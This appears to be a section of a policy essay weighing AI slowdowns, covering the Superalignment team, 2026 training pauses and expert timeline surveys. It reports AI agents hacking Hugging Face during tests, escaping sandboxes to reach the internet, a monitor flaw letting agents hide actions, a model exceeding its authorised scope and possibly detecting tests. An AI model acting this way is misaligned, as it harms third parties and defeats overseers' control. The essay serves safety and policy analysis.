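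Markets would probably fall sharply under either plan. The reader who would dismantle the chip industry guesses that announcing Plan A would cause a crash 30% to 50% as large as announcing a dismantling would. Plan A begins with a temporary stop, and investors wouldn't know whether governments would ever lift it. If the guess about the crash is right, Plan A has less of a political advantage at the start than later, when people begin to benefit from AI.

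A halt is harder to end safely than to break. Suppose governments require convincing evidence that the next generation of AI will be safe before lifting a halt, but researchers can only get that evidence by studying models that the halt forbids. The condition can never be met, so the halt continues until somebody breaks it. A halt that could end safely would have to allow some exceptions, such as letting a few jointly run laboratories train slightly stronger models and then stop again. It would then begin to resemble Carlsmith's restraint in stages.

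Raymond Arnold, whom Mowshowitz cites, thinks the choice between a slowdown and a halt depends heavily on how long the deal would hold. Nobody can know this when the deal begins, so starting with a design that governments can change later has some value. Davidson argues in the Forethought essay that governments should limit chips first for this reason. If they later find that more computing power would make AI safer, they can build more data centres, although this would take a while. If they build the data centres first and then find that they can't detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to destroy machines on which much of the economy depends.

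## What time-limited safety programmes and actual pauses have shown

No government or company has slowed AI for years so that alignment research could catch up. The closest examples are an OpenAI research programme that was planned for four years but ended in its first, and a handful of pauses in 2026 that lasted days or weeks. All were voluntary, and much of the evidence about them comes from the companies involved.

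### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it four years and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the problem of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to check that the team's methods detected the worst faults.

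The team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so members to other jobs in the company. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised share. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

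One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until 2026 without breaking its promise. A promise of computing power for safety research should therefore specify when the team will get it as well as how much.

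Five sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. On either account, the team had to compete with the rest of the company for chips, and it lost its best advocate when Sutskever fell out with Altman.

In December 2023, the team published experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to Claude. But according to Kahn's source, it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. The episode is poor evidence about how long alignment takes, because the team lasted less than a quarter of its planned four years and received far less computing power than OpenAI had promised. It is better evidence that a deadline doesn't protect safety research from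 a company's other priorities.

### The plan to buy time with voluntary commitments

Around 2024, many safety researchers hoped to gain time through promises from AI companies. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by one of the people who proposed such promises, sets out the plan in three steps. Companies would promise to stop building stronger models when tests showed that their models had become too dangerous. Researchers would then use AI systems that could double or triple their productivity but were still weak enough to control. Finally, they would turn the AI systems' work into technical and political solutions. The last step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it. One reader objected that this was the plan of one circle of researchers and that others in the field had always had different ones.

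The second part of *Have we already lost?* concludes that promises by individual companies are unlikely to hold. Most companies that followed Anthropic's example wrote weaker policies, many of which don't mention withdrawing a dangerous model. Anthropic then loosened its own policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

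This change fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. The change also means the policy offers the least protection when rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to skimp on safety.

According to the essay, practical methods for aligning current models have worked rather better than expected since 2024, but none of the more ambitious programmes, such as reverse-engineering neural networks, has had a major success. Two years may be too short for such research. The essay still answers no to the question in its title, partly because almost nobody wants to be killed by a misaligned AI.

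### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

A few months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI then found early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

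Most of the pauses that followed affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic's delay in November affected pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset.

| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research and products | After two weeks |
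| OpenAI, largest planned run | One very large reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Restarted on August 28 |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Less risky training | After several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests | After 11 days, on October 1 |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | January at the earliest |

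Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored the runs one by one as it made them safer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's work in the meantime, which was mostly on containing and monitoring the models. Engineers isolated the computers that run AI-written code and removed shared services that an agent might exploit.

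OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely serious breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The checks add roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. Experts told Fortune that the computing for investigating the attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

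Some of the work was on alignment. OpenAI applied its existing methods at more stages of training, for example to make models more honest about what they had done and less likely to cheat. It also wanted more evidence of good behaviour before it restarted the largest run. But it stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports encouraging results. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running research projects, some of which changed Astra's pretraining, so the pause does not explain much of it. OpenAI was also testing for a failure it already knew about, and Astra may have detected that it was being tested.

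Anthropic announced on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Its staff discovered this by reviewing 141,000 test runs. At the end of August, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted hacking tests by outside groups and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

### The September pause and a shelved model

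OpenAI's stronger defences soon failed when, on September 20, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems.

The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how its staff had set up services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no easy way for agents to do this without its monitors noticing. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on October 1.

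Outside reviewers were less reassuring about the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it relied on, but they had not verified this. The company published its account on October 23, about three weeks after training resumed, and two countries pausing together would need such information much sooner.

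At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it was much better at staying within its authorised scope. So either the improvement did not carry over to the next version or the earlier tests had missed part of the problem. Either is a problem for a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next.

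OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes hold back a finished model because of how it behaves. But OpenAI continued the series, later developing GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why the pauses mostly bought security work

Security work suits a short pause because engineers can find a vulnerability, patch it and attack the system again to test the patch, all within a few days. It's also obvious when to resume training, because the attacks stop working. A company that paused until it had ruled out hidden goals wouldn't know when to resume.

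Chen and colleagues' agents fixed some known alignment faults in small models within a few days. A two-week pause could therefore be useful if a company had a list of such faults and gave the idle chips to the people fixing them. In August, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first so that this work could resume before the rest.

A pause can also hold up alignment research. In September, OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally, so alignment researchers who studied those models or used them as assistants probably had to wait too. In AI 2040's failed tabletop exercises, governments made the same mistake and held up alignment research for years.

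OpenAI's two general training pauses add up to 25 days. In the first example of the slack model, alignment research finished two years late, and 25 extra days would have closed about 3% of that gap even if researchers had used every hour well. Pauses this short can't show whether a decade would be enough, but they do show that a company can quickly stop part of its training and restart it without collapsing.

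### Calls for an extra year or two

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He asked for "an extra year or two", which is far longer than any of the pauses but at most a fifth of the delay in the AI 2040 proposal. Employees of AI companies have also called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

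He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to accept outside evaluators too. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices.

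Governments have done less. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord could help outsiders find out about failures such as the one in September, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

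The United States and China had also agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The United States calls the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese government calls them an AI dialogue. Regular talks would make it easier for officials to negotiate a slowdown, but an incident channel, unlike the AI 2040 proposal, doesn't limit what either country trains.

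### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if it was still not satisfied then. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and protection against theft than it could yet provide. Unlike the summer pauses, this delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so investor pressure doesn't make a voluntary delay impossible.

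*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a substantial delay for Anthropic in that sense, but it adds only modest time for alignment work. If the time horizon, the length of tasks models can complete, doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the pause.

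The change in staffing may matter more than the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will follow. If these engineers stay in their new roles after January, alignment research will go faster and capabilities research will probably go slower. But much of the early work was again on security, including fixing more than 18,000 weaknesses in the company's own systems.

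Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors.

Suppose a company produced a new frontier model every three months and needed each model's help to begin the next. A 14-day wait would make each round about 15% longer, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it 66% to 99% longer. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. The longer wait might still cancel much of the speed-up METR measured, but the shorter one would not.

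Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposed wait would exempt safety work. The proposal is therefore one of the few practical attempts to slow capabilities research without slowing automated alignment research. The distinction would be hard to enforce, though evaluators inside the company could at least see what the new model was doing.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages other companies to race, and that even its best safety practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei thinks that careful companies can make the risks very small. He considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

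Amodei no longer thinks voluntary measures are enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block training as well as releases. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

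Amodei would set the pace by capability, much as Carlsmith would. A government agency would choose capability thresholds, and a company could train or deploy a model beyond them only if safety had improved to match. He doesn't propose values for the thresholds. The agency could probably measure capability well enough to apply this rule, but it would also have to judge whether alignment had kept up, and nobody has a good measure of that yet.

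## Surveys and forecasts: how much time experts expect and what pace they want

Nobody can measure how close alignment research is to finishing, so governments deciding whether to slow AI progress would have to rely partly on expert judgement. Experts' forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2027 to the end of the century, and AI researchers are almost evenly divided over whether progress should be faster or slower. None of the surveys below asked how many years alignment research needs.

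### When experts expect advanced AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in past forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, it asked them about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

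The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057. The panelists were also predicting what other panelists would agree on, which may differ from when they think AGI will exist. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the panel's use of such questions, though a commenter there points out that asking about other people's views can encourage honest answers.

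The panel has recently underestimated progress. Its experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but if the horizon doubles every four months, it goes from three hours to eight in less than six months.

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest survey, from December 2024. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

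The AI 2040 team expects the shortest timelines, and its forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called it a huge weakness of forecasting from time horizons that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any would.

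In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The new forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one company, and the group warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

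### Why the dates are hard to compare

| Forecast | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's human researchers | 2027 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
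| AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reported the second date as 2116 in the 2023 survey. The gap is puzzling because if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't automate. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though Portfolio mentions the different definitions and wording as partial explanations. Either date alone would give a misleading idea of how long researchers think there is to prepare.

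Survey answers about AGI depend on how the term is defined. The online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% said reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

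None of these milestones marks the end of the window for alignment. A system could become impossible to oversee while it was still worse than people at law or nursing. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only commercially available systems. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, has a question on when someone will have "publicly announced" a general AI system, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). Neither would count a dangerous model that a company kept to itself. The superhuman AI researcher is more relevant to Plan A, because its arrival could leave very little time for alignment.

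The forecasts also make different assumptions about policy. The AI Futures forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted. The Forecasting Research Institute's published question has no such condition, so some panelists may have chosen late dates because they expect governments to intervene. Those dates therefore can't support an argument that government intervention is unnecessary.

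### How expected dates change the case for a slowdown

Suppose alignment research needs 12 years. Someone who thinks 25 years are available would expect to have 13 to spare, so a ten-year slowdown would mostly delay new medicines and other benefits. If they thought only three years were available, they would expect to fall nine years short, and the same slowdown would leave one year to spare, as long as it didn't delay the research. Two people who differ only on how much time is available could therefore disagree about the AI 2040 proposal.

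Mowshowitz considers the claim that superintelligence isn't coming soon the loudest objection to the proposal and in some ways the best. He mentions Joshua Saxe, who wonders why people learned nothing from the failed prediction that AI would replace radiologists. Timothy B. Lee's slightly different objection concerns how much superintelligence could do, not when it will arrive. He says both sides hold their views so intuitively that meaningful discussion is hard.

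Doubting that advanced AI will arrive soon is a good reason to reject a costly slowdown now only if the doubter is fairly sure it won't. Suppose someone puts an 80% chance on the 25-year window and a 20% chance on the three-year one. By their own estimate, alignment research has a 20% chance of finishing too late without a slowdown, even though they expect to have decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

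A person with these beliefs might prefer to build the means for a slowdown now and use them only if progress stays fast. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government for something similar. This approach would be less disruptive than slowing down immediately, but with a three-year window people would have very little time to notice that progress was staying fast and act.

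### Whether real-world effects lag behind test scores

Richard Ngo, who criticised the handover date in the AI 2040 scenario, also thinks AI 2040 accepts too readily that AI capabilities will suddenly take off. He thinks that if people 10 or 20 years ago had been told how well today's AI systems do on tests, they would have expected a transformed world, in which AI had made far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or destroyed most office jobs. He finds the effects so far underwhelming, apart from AI companies' revenues, and asks why the next decade should be different.

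He offers several possible explanations. AI systems may rely more on memorisation than people do, in which case their test scores exaggerate how well they would handle unfamiliar work. A few tasks that AI does badly may slow down everything else. He favours a third explanation, that many capable minds don't automatically produce progress. Psychology has employed many intelligent people for decades, yet he thinks they have not produced a robust understanding of the mind. A data centre full of clever AI researchers could have the same problem. His median forecast is that control over AI will matter about as much in 10 to 20 years as control over the American or Chinese military does now.

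Some evidence from businesses fits Ngo's description. The Week's *Is AI really enabling productivity gains?* reports that in a survey of 6,000 executives, more than 80% saw no discernible effect of AI on employment or productivity. Naam's finding that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than in tests also fits the description.

Kokotajlo replied that he sympathised with Ngo's other criticisms but not this one. He had published predictions about the effects of AI since 2021 and thought they had been fairly accurate overall. He had overestimated AI-powered persuasion, but his group had underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and how much AI would add to economic growth. He also argued that using AI to speed up AI research is a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. Another reader said that people who knew only that AI would complete three-hour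 programming tasks 80% of the time would have predicted roughly the revenue AI coding tools now earn.

Kokotajlo's point about AI research matters most for Plan A. Companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, but an AI developer can use its own model immediately. The time available to solve alignment could therefore shrink while most executives notice no change. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has begun, though they don't show that AI research will keep accelerating. Ngo's comparison with psychology is a reason to doubt both that it will and that a billion AI researchers could solve alignment in a few years.

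### What pace researchers want

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about a rival getting ahead. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the 675 answers, and Portfolio reports the results from December 2024.

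| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38.4% | 34% |

The reported 2024 shares add up to only 97%. In 2023, 22.8% of researchers chose "somewhat faster" and 15.6% chose "much faster". About a third wanted slower progress in both years, but the share who wanted it much slower nearly doubled. The median answer was the current speed in both years. Researchers had to weigh everything AI might do for humanity, so those who wanted faster progress may have been thinking of medicine rather than alignment.

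Support for slowing down may have grown since then. Almost 40% of the researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is nearly ten points even if the sample was random. Cybernews also asked about frontier AI rather than all AI progress, so the higher figure doesn't prove that researchers have changed their minds.

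Researchers agree much more about safety research. In 2024, 72% wanted more or much more of it. Many researchers who would oppose a slowdown might therefore support a rule that made companies use more of their computing power for safety.

### Whether alignment will be ready in time

Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve alignment if they had enough time and carried out Plan A really well. But in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says his overall view is that "we are not going to solve these problems in time". He acknowledges that views vary widely on how hard the problem is.

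*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other safety researchers' estimates of the danger. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His condition suggests he thinks restraint would help, but it doesn't indicate how many years of restraint are needed.

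The wider field is less pessimistic. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The share who wanted slower progress hardly changed over that year, so researchers who see more danger don't necessarily conclude that AI should slow down. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four versions of the risk question got similar answers in 2023, so these estimates seem less sensitive to wording than the forecast arrival dates.

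Survey results still depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60% before a public event at Harvard. People who attend a discussion of AI risk are probably more worried about it than most, though the question's wording also differed slightly.

AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers to its 2024 survey, and about 10% responded. The survey probably reached too few people at frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew from. This matters because company researchers and academics seem to expect different futures. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of these, 20 named automating AI research as one of the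 most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased models, though they also have more reason to believe in their employers' products.

The responses were also nearly two years old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. They predate the Hugging Face attack and most of the recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. A newer survey might produce earlier dates, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. The panel's experts also disagree a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

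To estimate the slack, surveyors would have to ask how long alignment research will take as well as when dangerous systems will arrive. They would also have to define "solving alignment", since researchers disagree about how much certainty that requires. Researchers could then give one estimate for people working with today's models and another for people helped by trustworthy, expert-level AI. If most alignment researchers shared Kokotajlo's view that the work would go far faster with such AI, that would support pausing at that level of capability. If most thought people could finish in five years with today's models, the case for starting a slowdown now would be much stronger.
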